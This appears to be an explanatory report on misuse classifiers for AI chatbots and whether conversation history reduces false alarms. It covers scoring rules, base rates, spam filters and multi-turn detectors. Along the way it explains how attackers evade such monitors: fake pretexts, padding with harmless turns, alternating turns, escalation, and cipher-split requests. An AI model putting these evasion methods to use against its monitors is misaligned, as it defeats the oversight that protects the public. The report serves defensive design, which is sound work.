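# Using Conversation History to Reduce False Alarms in AI Misuse Detection

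## How misuse classifiers read a conversation and what their false alarms cost

A misuse classifier is a model or rule that scores text for signs that someone is using an AI system to do harm. Companies that sell access to large language models run these classifiers alongside the model, mainly to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The classifiers miss some of these people, and they also stop users, such as security engineers, biologists or programmers hunting a bug, who have ordinary reasons for asking. Showing the classifier more of the conversation might reduce these false alarms, because earlier messages often reveal why someone is asking. However, users write those messages themselves, so someone who intends harm could make up an innocent reason.

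Suppose a chatbot receives the same question, word for word, in three conversations: could an attacker use this software bug to run their own code, and how? The first user opens with the question. The second is a developer who has spent an hour working on her own program with the chatbot, has found the bug there, and wants to know how serious it is before deciding whether the fix can wait. The third is an attacker who has spent an hour on harmless chat written to look like the developer's. A classifier that reads only the latest message has to score all three the same. One that reads the whole conversation can tell the first user from the developer. But if it gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, the attacker gets it too, since their transcripts may not differ in any way that matters.

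The question also falls near the line between what Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, allows and what it blocks. On the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says that all users may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation, which means checking that a flaw can really be exploited. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the company lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", since both professionals and criminals do it every day. On this account, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A transcript can contain claims about both but can't prove them. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block such work until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

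Some attackers do pose as legitimate users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini, Google's model, to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini declined, but it helped once the attacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which people practise breaking into systems. Google says that the attacker kept up this pretext for several weeks, and that the same prompts would have been benign from a real player. The pretext needed only a sentence or so at the top of a prompt. Faking an hour-long conversation about work would take more effort and should be harder to detect.

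### What a classifier sees and what it can do

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three choices: which part of the interaction it reads, when it gives a score, and how it computes that score. In the cases of the developer and the impostor, the result depends almost entirely on which part the monitor reads.

Message-level detection scores each message alone. An exchange classifier scores the model's response, using the input and earlier conversation as context. Conversation-level detection assesses all or much of a conversation, and account-level detection combines evidence from several conversations of one user or organisation. Deployed products combine these methods. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory,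 files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards had become better at handling context across conversations, and that its monitors now see more context for users it considers high-risk.

Many misuse classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models trained or prompted to detect misuse. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, two examples that Pramod and colleagues cite, read a written policy and output "safe" or "unsafe". An activation probe is much smaller. It uses the protected model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the protected model has already computed the states, the probe adds almost no computation.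 For one open model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. Google has also added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

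In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious items to one that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage adds only some computing time, so the company can let that stage flag liberally.

Users notice the final verdict, and its effect on them depends on what the company does with it. The simplest response is to block the request. Anthropic often sends it to a less capable model instead, and the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder measure, adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer. Some flags go to human reviewers. Others count against the account, so a mistake can affect other people who use it. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer organisation does not label its individual end users, the whole organisation, including people who typed nothing suspicious, may temporarily lose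 access once suspicious activity in its traffic passes a limit.

Companies accept many of these false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new classifier added to close one reported loophole caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. In biology, the company went further and blocked almost every query at launch. An August update then cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which suggests that the first version had caught a lot of harmless traffic. The reduction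 came from a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about benign uses, so better use of history is only one way to reduce false alarms.

### Error rates and refusal rates

A classifier gives each item a score and flags items that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, and recall is the share that it catches. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent users. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

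To choose a threshold, a developer needs a sample of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a widely used public set of real chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected the set by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record what they wrote (*WildChat*, 2024). It holds 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

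WildChat is an imperfect measure of false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say it contains a rich variety of toxic uses, so some refusals on it are correct. Its conversations are also short, averaging about two and a half turns, and most have only one, as *WildFeedback* (2024) notes. A threshold that gives few alarms on WildChat may still give many in an hour-long debugging session. The set is also not much help with account records. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses scrambled IP addresses in a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, to link conversations that may come from the same user, but treats the user-level results with caution and leaves out the data from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in traffic.

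Companies most readily publish the production refusal rate, the share of all real traffic that a classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. It is easy to mistake for a false-positive rate, and Anthropic's own publications describe one number both ways. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, presents the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper's definition is safer to use because nobody sorted the month's traffic into harmful and harmless queries to compute the figure.

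The two rates are connected:

refusal rate = (share of harmful traffic × recall) + (share of harmless traffic × false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier refuses 500 queries in a million (0.05%). If 100 of the million are harmful and it catches 90, then 410 refusals are mistakes and the false-positive rate is 0.041%. If 500 are harmful and it catches 450, only 50 refusals are mistakes and the false-positive rate is 0.005%, about an eighth as high. The published refusal rate would be the same in both cases. It is still useful as a rough ceiling, because the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate when misuse is rare.

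It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per message or per conversation. A message-level detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages sounds accurate, but the developer in the example may send fifty messages in an afternoon. If the errors were independent, she would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors cluster on certain topics, so the average across fifty-message conversations would be lower, but the figure for someone who writes about exploits all afternoon could well be higher.

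### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. If 100 out of one million conversations are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. These numbers are illustrative, and no company has published the true share of harmful conversations in a form that could replace them.

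| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 90% recall, 0.05% false-positive rate | 90 | about 500 | about 15% |
| 100% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 100 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

Halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles the share of alarms that are correct, while perfect recall barely changes it. This is the statistical case for using history to clear people. If history such as the developer's hour of work could remove half the false alarms without letting more attackers through, reviewers would read far less for each real case. That condition is demanding, though, because the same history may also excuse harmful conversations, and there are only 90 of those to begin with.

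Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because misuse is rare in the world but common in test sets built to study it, as Pramod and colleagues observe. One part of their benchmark has 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations. On that mix, more than 99% of the alarms from the detector in the table's top row would be correct. They also report how much misuse their monitors catch while wrongly flagging up to 10% of harmless conversations. That allowance is sensible for comparing monitors, but it would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the imaginary million conversations.

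Published figures for the share of alarms that are correct should be read with the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for a monitor that reviews cybersecurity content in conversations with a coding model. The monitor was correct about 37.1% of the user prompts it flagged and 24.1% of the model responses it flagged. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, and says that it accepted more false alarms in order to catch more misuse. Most alarms were therefore wrong on these difficult cases, but the share could differ on ordinary traffic, whose mix of cases the test did not try to reproduce.

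An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the million conversations concern security work and that all 1,000 false alarms fall among them. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but about one in ten of the security conversations ends in a false alarm. These users' earlier messages are also the most informative about what they are doing.

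### Three uses of history

A classifier can use conversation history to interpret the current message, to make a misuse flag more likely, or to make one less likely. People often call all three uses "adding context", which obscures their quite different risks.

Interpretation is the use of conversation history to work out what a message means. Anthropic reports that during tests of its earlier classifiers, attackers got a model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", and the answer looked innocent until a classifier read it together with the question. The history can also clear a user of suspicion. If earlier turns show that "this bug" is in a fifty-line exercise the user wrote ten minutes ago, an answer about that exercise is of little use against anybody else.

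A system adds suspicion when it treats a request more strictly because of what came before it. According to an OpenAI help page, after a high volume of recent requests that look risky, every request from the account may go through extra checks for a while, including requests unrelated to security or biology. History can also expose gradual escalation, an attack that starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards a harmful one. The best-known form is Crescendo. OpenAI names "a pattern of escalation" as one ground for acting against an account. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate. This use of history also produces false alarms. A penetration tester, for example, collects flags by doing her job. According to Anthropic, a flagged request that stays in the conversation may trigger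 Fable 5's safeguards again when the user switches back to that model.

A classifier can lower a request's score because the earlier messages make the person look legitimate, even though the request means the same thing and the answer would be just as useful to an attacker. This relies on a guess about who is typing. Developers hope history will reduce suspicion in this way, but it is also the use of history that an attacker most wants to exploit. Nobody gains by making their own record look worse, whereas an hour of harmless-looking conversation takes little effort to write, and even less if another chatbot writes it. Long earlier text can also influence the protected model itself, as in many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

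OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security professionals lower suspicion using evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI asks frequent users of its riskier cyber capabilities to verify their identity, and Anthropic asks applicants for details of their organisation and a description of their security work. An impostor can lie in an application too, but somebody else can check those claims.

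## What probability theory says about lowering suspicion after harmless turns

An hour of harmless conversation should count in a user's favour only if people planning misuse are less likely to produce one. Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds of misuse are the probability that a conversation is misuse divided by the probability that it isn't. With 100 harmful conversations in a million, the odds before anyone types are 1 to 9,999. Each turn then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often misusers send such a turn at that point in such a conversation, divided by how often honest users do. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

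log odds after n turns = prior log odds + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

sₜ = log [ P(turn t | earlier turns, misuse) ÷ P(turn t | earlier turns, honest use) ]

In natural logarithms, a score of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds and −0.7 roughly halves them. The prior in this example is −9.2, so it takes a lot of evidence to make misuse likely. A flag from the detector in the top row of the earlier table has a likelihood ratio of 900, or +6.8. This raises the total to −2.4 and the probability of misuse to about 8%.

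The second formula includes the earlier turns because they can change how strongly a question indicates misuse. Suppose one honest user in 10,000 opens a conversation by asking how to exploit a bug, but one in 50 asks after an hour of debugging. If one misuser in ten asks the question at either point, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 for the opening question and 5 for the later one. A detector that scores each turn in isolation and then adds up the scores misses this effect. It may also count the same fact several times, since ten turns about one program are not independent pieces of evidence.

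A harmless turn has a negative score only if misusers send such turns less often than honest users do. A score of −0.5 means that misusers send them about 61% as often. Ten such turns add up to −5, which divides the odds of misuse by almost 150. That may be right while misusers go straight to their request. Once they start to imitate honest users, the ratio of the two rates approaches one, its logarithm approaches zero, and harmless turns should not lower suspicion, however many there are. If misusers overdo the imitation, harmless-looking turns become evidence against the user.

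In practice, only some attackers would imitate honest users. If a share λ of attackers copies honest histories perfectly, attackers as a group produce any given harmless history at least λ times as often as honest users do. The likelihood ratio for the whole history then can't fall below λ, so the credit can't exceed −log λ. If one attacker in ten is an imitator, the credit is at most 2.3, however long the harmless conversation. This is a principled reason to cap the credit, but nobody knows λ, and it would probably rise once attackers learned that a company was giving credit.

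### Four ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule follows the formula and keeps a running sum. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total leaves a fixed interval, then declares misuse if it left at the top and honest use if it left at the bottom. Other detectors take the average of the turn scores, or the maximum. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a rule that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up scores as Wald's test does but never lets the total go below zero:

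new total = max(0, old total + score of this turn)

Wald's test assumes that all the observations come from one source, either honest or harmful. CUSUM is designed to detect a change at an unknown time, so it better fits a user who sends harmless messages before making the harmful request they had planned.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm at a score of 3 or above. One attacker sends ten harmless turns that score −0.5 each, then a request that scores +4. A second attacker sends the same ten harmless turns, then five mildly suspicious ones that score +0.8 each.

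| Rule | Last turn at +4 | Last five turns at +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | −1, misses | −1, misses |
| Average | −0.09, misses | −0.07, misses |
| Maximum | 4, flags | 0.8, misses |
| CUSUM | 4, flags | 4, flags |
| Sum with credit capped at 1 | 3, flags | 3, flags |
| Sum with credit capped at 2 | 2, misses | 2, misses |

Three harmless turns would have been enough to get the +4 request past the running sum. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the average, because the attacker can bring the average as close to −0.5 as they like by chatting for longer. Harmless turns don't affect the maximum, but it misses a pattern that builds up over several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for this pattern, in which every turn stays below the threshold while the session as a whole becomes unsafe.

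The capped sums lie between CUSUM, which gives harmless turns no credit against later suspicious ones, and the plain sum, which gives unlimited credit. By the formula above, a cap of 1 is right if about 37% of attackers imitate honest users, and a cap of 2 is right if about 14% do. Whether the detector catches either attacker in the table depends on which of these guesses is used.

Wald's test can also stop too early. With both error rates set at 5%, its limits are about +3 and −3. Six harmless turns bring the total to −3, at which point the test classifies the user as honest and stops without checking the eleventh turn.

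In CUSUM, harmless turns don't offset later suspicious ones, but they still lower suspicion that has already built up. An attacker can therefore alternate between harmful and harmless turns. After a turn scoring +0.8, two turns scoring −0.5 each bring the total back to zero. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes such on-off attacks on power networks and notes that they work best when the operator insists on very few false alarms, because the threshold then has to be high.

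An honest engineer could produce the same eleven scores as the first attacker, with ten turns of work on her program followed by a question that scores +4. Because the scores are identical, the rules in the table, and any other way of combining the scores, must treat the two users alike. Raising the cap from 1 to 2, for example, would spare her a false alarm but also let the attacker through. A more accurate score for the last turn could separate them. If the classifier recognised that her question concerned a harmless exercise and scored it at +1.5, even the maximum rule would let her continue. Evidence from outside the text, such as an identity check, could also separate them.

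The maximum is the safest of these rules against padding with harmless turns, but its false alarms add up over a long conversation, as they do for any message-level detector. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn becomes about 4.9% over 50 independent turns. Lowering that to 0.1% per conversation would require a rate of about 0.002% per turn, and a threshold that strict would miss more attackers. CUSUM will also eventually raise a false alarm on anyone, so statisticians describe it by the average time between false alarms instead of a false-positive rate. If that average is 1,000 turns, a 50-turn conversation has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm.

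### Two detectors for chat conversations

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) studies firewalls that sit between an application and a language model and must decide within a fraction of a second, without consulting another model. Such a firewall searches each user message for suspicious phrases and scores it between 0 and 1. Corll first tried a weighted average that counted later turns more heavily, and proved that it has a ceiling. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there has been one turn or twenty. Five of nine handcrafted attacks scored between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7, although every user turn in those five contained a suspicious phrase.

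Corll's replacement starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that contain any suspicious phrase. It also adds smaller amounts for variety and escalation, and a large bonus for repeated attempts. A conversation with four turns at 0.5 now scores 0.95. In a test with 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all from WildChat, the formula caught 90.8% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.20%.

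Harmless turns can still hide an attack from this formula, because the share of suspicious turns is an average over the whole conversation. Four turns at 0.3 give a score of 0.75, which triggers a block. Adding one harmless turn before them lowers the share to four-fifths and the score to 0.66, so the conversation passes. Corll reports that 15 of the 54 missed attacks opened with harmless turns that had lowered the share in this way. The test set also includes 60 conversations with one suspicious turn among three or four harmless ones, and Corll labels all of these harmless. That label is sensible if the suspicious turn is a stray phrase, but an attack that needs only one answer would follow the same pattern.

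The attacks in the test are synthetic, assembled from phrases in a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The formula caught none of a separate set of attacks like Crescendo, because their innocuous language contains no telltale phrases. If 100 in a million conversations were harmful, the formula would catch about 91 of them and raise about 12,000 false alarms.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to the internal states of the protected model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. At each turn, a small network converts these states into a risk score between 0 and 1. The system converts the score to log odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total is high but still under the alarm threshold, a second network simulates eight hostile and eight harmless continuations, each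 three turns long. If the hostile ones would raise the total much more than the harmless ones, the system raises the alarm early.

On the largest of three benchmarks, with about 30,000 attack conversations, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7.9%, on average 1.11 turns before the model would have complied. Accumulating evidence with CUSUM removed over 40% of the false alarms, since the false-positive rate was 13.8% without it. But without CUSUM, SafeDream also caught more attacks (93.8%) and raised alarms earlier. Detection depended heavily on the order of the turns, and the AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.633 when Yan and colleagues shuffled them.

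SafeDream's scores only roughly approximate the ones in Bayes' rule. The model's internal state at turn ten already reflects turns one to nine, so adding up the scores counts some evidence more than once. The reported false-positive rate may also be too low. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and Yan and colleagues replaced any in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. This excludes people like the engineer, whose honest question looks alarming. The system also needs access to the model's internal states, and Yan and colleagues tested it on only one model.

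### Good words in spam

Spam filters had the same problem two decades ago. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, adds up log-likelihood ratios for the words in an email, as the running sum does for turns. Words that are more common in legitimate email than in spam have negative weights, so a spammer can add them to a message until the total falls below the threshold.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), estimated how many such "good words" a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set both to block 10% of legitimate email.

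| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word lists | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send a few thousand test emails | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send more than 60,000 test emails | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary email, missing 31% less spam. But it was easier to beat once the spammer could send test messages, because it gave some words very large negative weights. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a stricter limit of 5% on false positives, the filters became even more vulnerable. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

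The only remedy they found that worked was to retrain the filters often on attacked messages. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. In Bayesian terms, the new data included spam with the good words, so those words no longer counted as evidence that a message was legitimate. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, found that after they added 30 good words to half of the spam in the training data, good words even made the filter more likely to call a new message spam. They also point out that retraining works only if the next attack uses the same words.

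Jorgensen and colleagues' own defence was a version of the maximum, which divided each email into parts and flagged the email if any part looked like spam. The best version sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, so that added good words went into a separate group. With 500 good words added to half of the spam, and the share of correct alarms held at 90%, recall fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. For ordinary logistic regression it fell from 98.6% to 56.7%. Cutting each email in half worked much less well, with recall falling to 67.3%, and to 50.6% when they scattered the good words through the message. A detector that reads a conversation in fixed blocks could have the same weakness, since an attacker can choose what else goes in each block.

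A more drastic defence is to give no credit for harmless evidence. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained spam filters in which no word could have a negative weight, so no word could make a message look less like spam. Ordinary filters were 96.5% and 99.7% accurate on unaltered email from two datasets, but adding seven words typical of legitimate email got every spam message past the filter on the first dataset, and four were enough on the second. No number of added words could fool the constrained filters, but their accuracy was only 82.6% and 93.6%. Their precision and recall imply that the share of legitimate email they blocked rose from roughly 5% to 15% on the first dataset, and from well under 1% to about 7% on the second. These increases show how much ignoring harmless evidence can hurt honest users. Fleshman and colleagues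 suggest running an ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack.

Some researchers looked for a compromise. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and give credit only for words from a particular person's vocabulary that a spammer would be unlikely to guess. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), the filter estimates how likely a spammer would be to turn some other message into the one it has received. This resembles the mixture of imitators and other attackers above and requires a similar guess about what attackers do. Spam filters have remained vulnerable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), one well-chosen word raised the false-negative rate of a naive Bayes filter from 19% to 50%, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*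 (2025) reviews later tests in which added words still sharply reduced accuracy.

Spam is an imperfect comparison for chat because earlier turns in a conversation can change what the last one means. A spam filter loses little by ignoring good words, which usually have nothing to do with the sales pitch, but a detector that ignored all earlier turns would lose information it needs. Harmless text may still weaken a detector much as good words weaken a spam filter, and experiments with long inputs have measured this effect.

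### How much harm an attacker can do before the alarm

CUSUM has a strong guarantee against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Let γ be the average number of turns between false alarms, and let the delay be the number of turns it takes to detect an attack after it starts. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same γ has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Gary Lorden had already shown that this delay is close to log γ divided by the average score of a harmful turn. If harmful turns average +0.8 and γ is 1,000, the delay is about nine turns, and making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles it. Both results assume that turns are independent and that the distributions of harmless and harmful turns are known, but neither assumption is true of chat.

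They also assume that the attacker doesn't change behaviour in response to the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an attacker who knows γ and makes each harmful observation look more like a harmless one as γ grows. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ, so the detector can take about as long to notice the attack as it would to raise a false alarm.

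Such an attacker has to be gentle, which limits the damage. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse this limit for a noisy signal that the attacker pushes upwards. They define damage as the strength of the push multiplied by the time until the alarm, and prove that the maximum damage grows with the square root of γ, so making false alarms four times rarer doubles the worst-case damage. By their formulas, with γ at 10,000, an attacker who pushes with strength 1 lasts about 15 units of time and does 15 units of damage, while one who pushes with strength 0.01 lasts about 5,600 units of time and does about 56 units of damage.

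The square-root result is reassuring only if more harmful behavior is also more visible to the classifier. A fraudster who steals a little at a time fits the model well enough. But someone who needs a single answer may get it in one turn, and if the classifier scores that turn as harmless, the running suspicion score doesn't rise. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a CUSUM monitor caught only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 15.1% of the other conversations, because the attack turns scored much like harmless ones.

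Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves two results about attackers who adapt. The first concerns a system that runs without further checks once it has passed a test. If an attacker behaves exactly like an honest party until the checks end and then misbehaves, the harm is proportional to the time that remains. A stricter test doesn't help as long as honest parties still pass it. Singh tried this with AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 test histories passed, but the attacker then caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none in 191 tasks without an attack. A chat detector that stopped checking after enough harmless turns, as Wald's test does at its lower limit, would be open to the same strategy.

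The second result concerns a monitor that shuts the system down permanently at the first alarm. After each task, it records whether a violation occurred and compares the record with a tolerated rate of violations. A monitor that tests for only one higher rate can fail. If it tolerates 22.5% and tests for 88%, its evidence of misuse falls on average when an attacker causes violations 50% of the time, because 50% fits the tolerated rate better. Such an attacker can keep causing harm in proportion to the number of tasks. Singh instead averages the evidence over many possible rates. The number of violations above the tolerated rate then grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of tasks. This holds for every sequence of actions, even if the attacker can see the monitor's current total.

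In live trials with 24 tasks each, an attacker who knew the rule and saw the total caused an average of 12.00 violations without monitoring, 4.71 with the single-rate monitor and 3.81 with Singh's. Part of the reduction came from shutting agents down, which cut the average number of tasks carried out from 24 to about 12. There were no false alarms in 48 trials without an attack.

A misuse classifier meets few of the conditions for this guarantee. Singh's monitor has a reliable record of every violation, but a classifier has only its own estimate of whether one occurred. The bound also doesn't count violations within the tolerated rate, and even one may be too many when the requests are for weapons. Finally, the guarantee requires a permanent shutdown, but an attacker who can open a new account starts again with the full allowance.

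## Experiments that judge the same messages with and without their history

Under probability theory, earlier turns can change what a later message means, but developers can't use the theory alone to work out how often they do. The simplest way to find out is to have people judge the same message alone and then with the preceding conversation. Researchers studying toxic comments on websites ran this experiment several times before chatbots were widely used.

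### Human judges

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers judged each comment alone, while a separate group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups disagreed about 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only in context and four only without it. For example, "Great argument!" reads differently after an insult. Nine to four is weak evidence that context makes comments seem toxic more often than it makes them seem harmless, but a larger set of 20,000 comments showed the same tendency. Workers called 0.6% of comments toxic when they saw them alone and 1.5% of a different sample when they saw the context.

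Two later studies found that context mostly leads to more lenient judgments. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with and without the earlier tweets in the thread. Context cut the share of tweets labeled abusive from 18% to 10%. Much of the change concerned swearing. The correlation between an abusive label and the presence of a swear word was 0.77 when workers saw a tweet alone but 0.39 when they saw the thread, since many of the people swearing were joking with friends.

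Context removed a larger proportion of the abusive labels in longer threads. Among tweets with one earlier tweet in the thread, the share labelled abusive fell from 20.0% to 11.6% with context, a 42% reduction. Among those with six or more, it fell from 14.1% to 6.2%, a 56% reduction. Tweets in long threads looked milder even without context.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from news sites. They scored each comment by the share of annotators who found it toxic. Showing the previous post lowered the score for 24.3% of comments and raised it for 9.6%. Some of this is noise, because ten people rated each comment alone and only five rated it in context, so even identical opinions could produce different shares. When the scores were reduced to a yes-or-no label, the label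 changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same proportion as on Wikipedia.

Menini and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia study differed from theirs because it was small and showed only one earlier comment. But Xenos and colleagues also showed only one, and still found that context mostly made comments seem less toxic. The type of discussion may matter more. If Wikipedia editors swear less than people on Twitter, fewer of their comments would seem toxic alone but harmless in context.

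Showing annotators the conversation can change a label without making it more accurate. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reread the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed in Menini and colleagues' data. Context had been necessary in 55% of these cases, or about 7% of the whole set. In 21% the label given without context was wrong, and in 14% the tweet was unclear with or without context. In the remaining 10%, the label given without context was right and the new one was wrong. Human readers, too, sometimes let the surrounding text excuse a message when it shouldn't. One of these tweets insulted a president, and annotators who had seen the angry discussion around it no longer called it toxic.

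Classifiers gained little from context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added the previous comment to the input of BERT, a language model, in several ways. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.76 without it and 0.73 to 0.75 with it. The AUC of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but chance could explain the difference. When context changes only one label in twenty, a classifier has few such examples to learn from and loses little by ignoring context. Xenos and colleagues found support for this explanation. Adding the previous post reduced Perspective's errors on comments where context had clearly changed people's opinion, but had no visible effect on the average over all comments.

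They also trained a model to predict which comments people would judge differently in context. It reached an AUC of 0.80 from the comment alone. A moderator could therefore look up the earlier discussion only for messages that seem likely to need it. A misuse classifier could do the same in a cascade, leaving much of the harmless text in a long conversation out of its calculations.

These studies predate ChatGPT, and guard models can now read whole conversations. Researchers have also collected attacks on chatbots in which no single message reveals the purpose, so context matters in far more than one case in twenty. The context in a comment thread is often somebody else's post, and nobody in these studies was trying to mislead the annotators, but a chatbot user writes half of the history and can influence the chatbot's replies.

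### Requests spread over several turns

The clearest recent gain from history comes from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026). Its detector, JDPI, uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing a point in space. Qiu and Li trained the encoder to put harmful inputs close to each other and far from harmless ones. They then clustered the examples of each kind and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. JDPI flags a new input if it is sufficiently closer to the nearest harmful prototype than to the nearest harmless one.

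The test used 896 conversations from a dataset named after the researcher Tom Gibbs. Of these, 568 are attacks that use a cipher to swap telltale words for innocent ones and spread the key and the encoded request over several turns. Another 168 use the same format for harmless purposes. The remaining 160 also have harmless purposes but contain toxic-sounding words.

JDPI gave a score after every user turn, and a single flag blocked the conversation. This is the maximum rule from the earlier comparison of scoring rules, so later harmless turns can't cancel a flag. Qiu and Li ran JDPI twice, once on each user turn alone and once on all the user's turns so far, joined into one text.

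| What JDPI read | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Of these, without toxic words | Of these, with toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current turn | 6.34% | 51.22% | 28.57% | 75.00% |
| All user turns so far | 4.23% | 21.95% | 0% | 45.00% |

Adding conversation history removed 96 of the 168 false alarms and caught 12 more attacks. Changing the single-turn version's threshold couldn't have achieved the same result. Qiu and Li would have had to raise it to bring the false-positive rate down to 21.95%, and the single-turn version would still have missed at least 6.34% of attacks.

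All 72 remaining false alarms were on conversations with toxic words. The harmless users in such conversations are the most like the developer who asks whether an attacker could exploit her bug, because their words look alarming. History helped them a good deal, but JDPI still blocked almost half of them.

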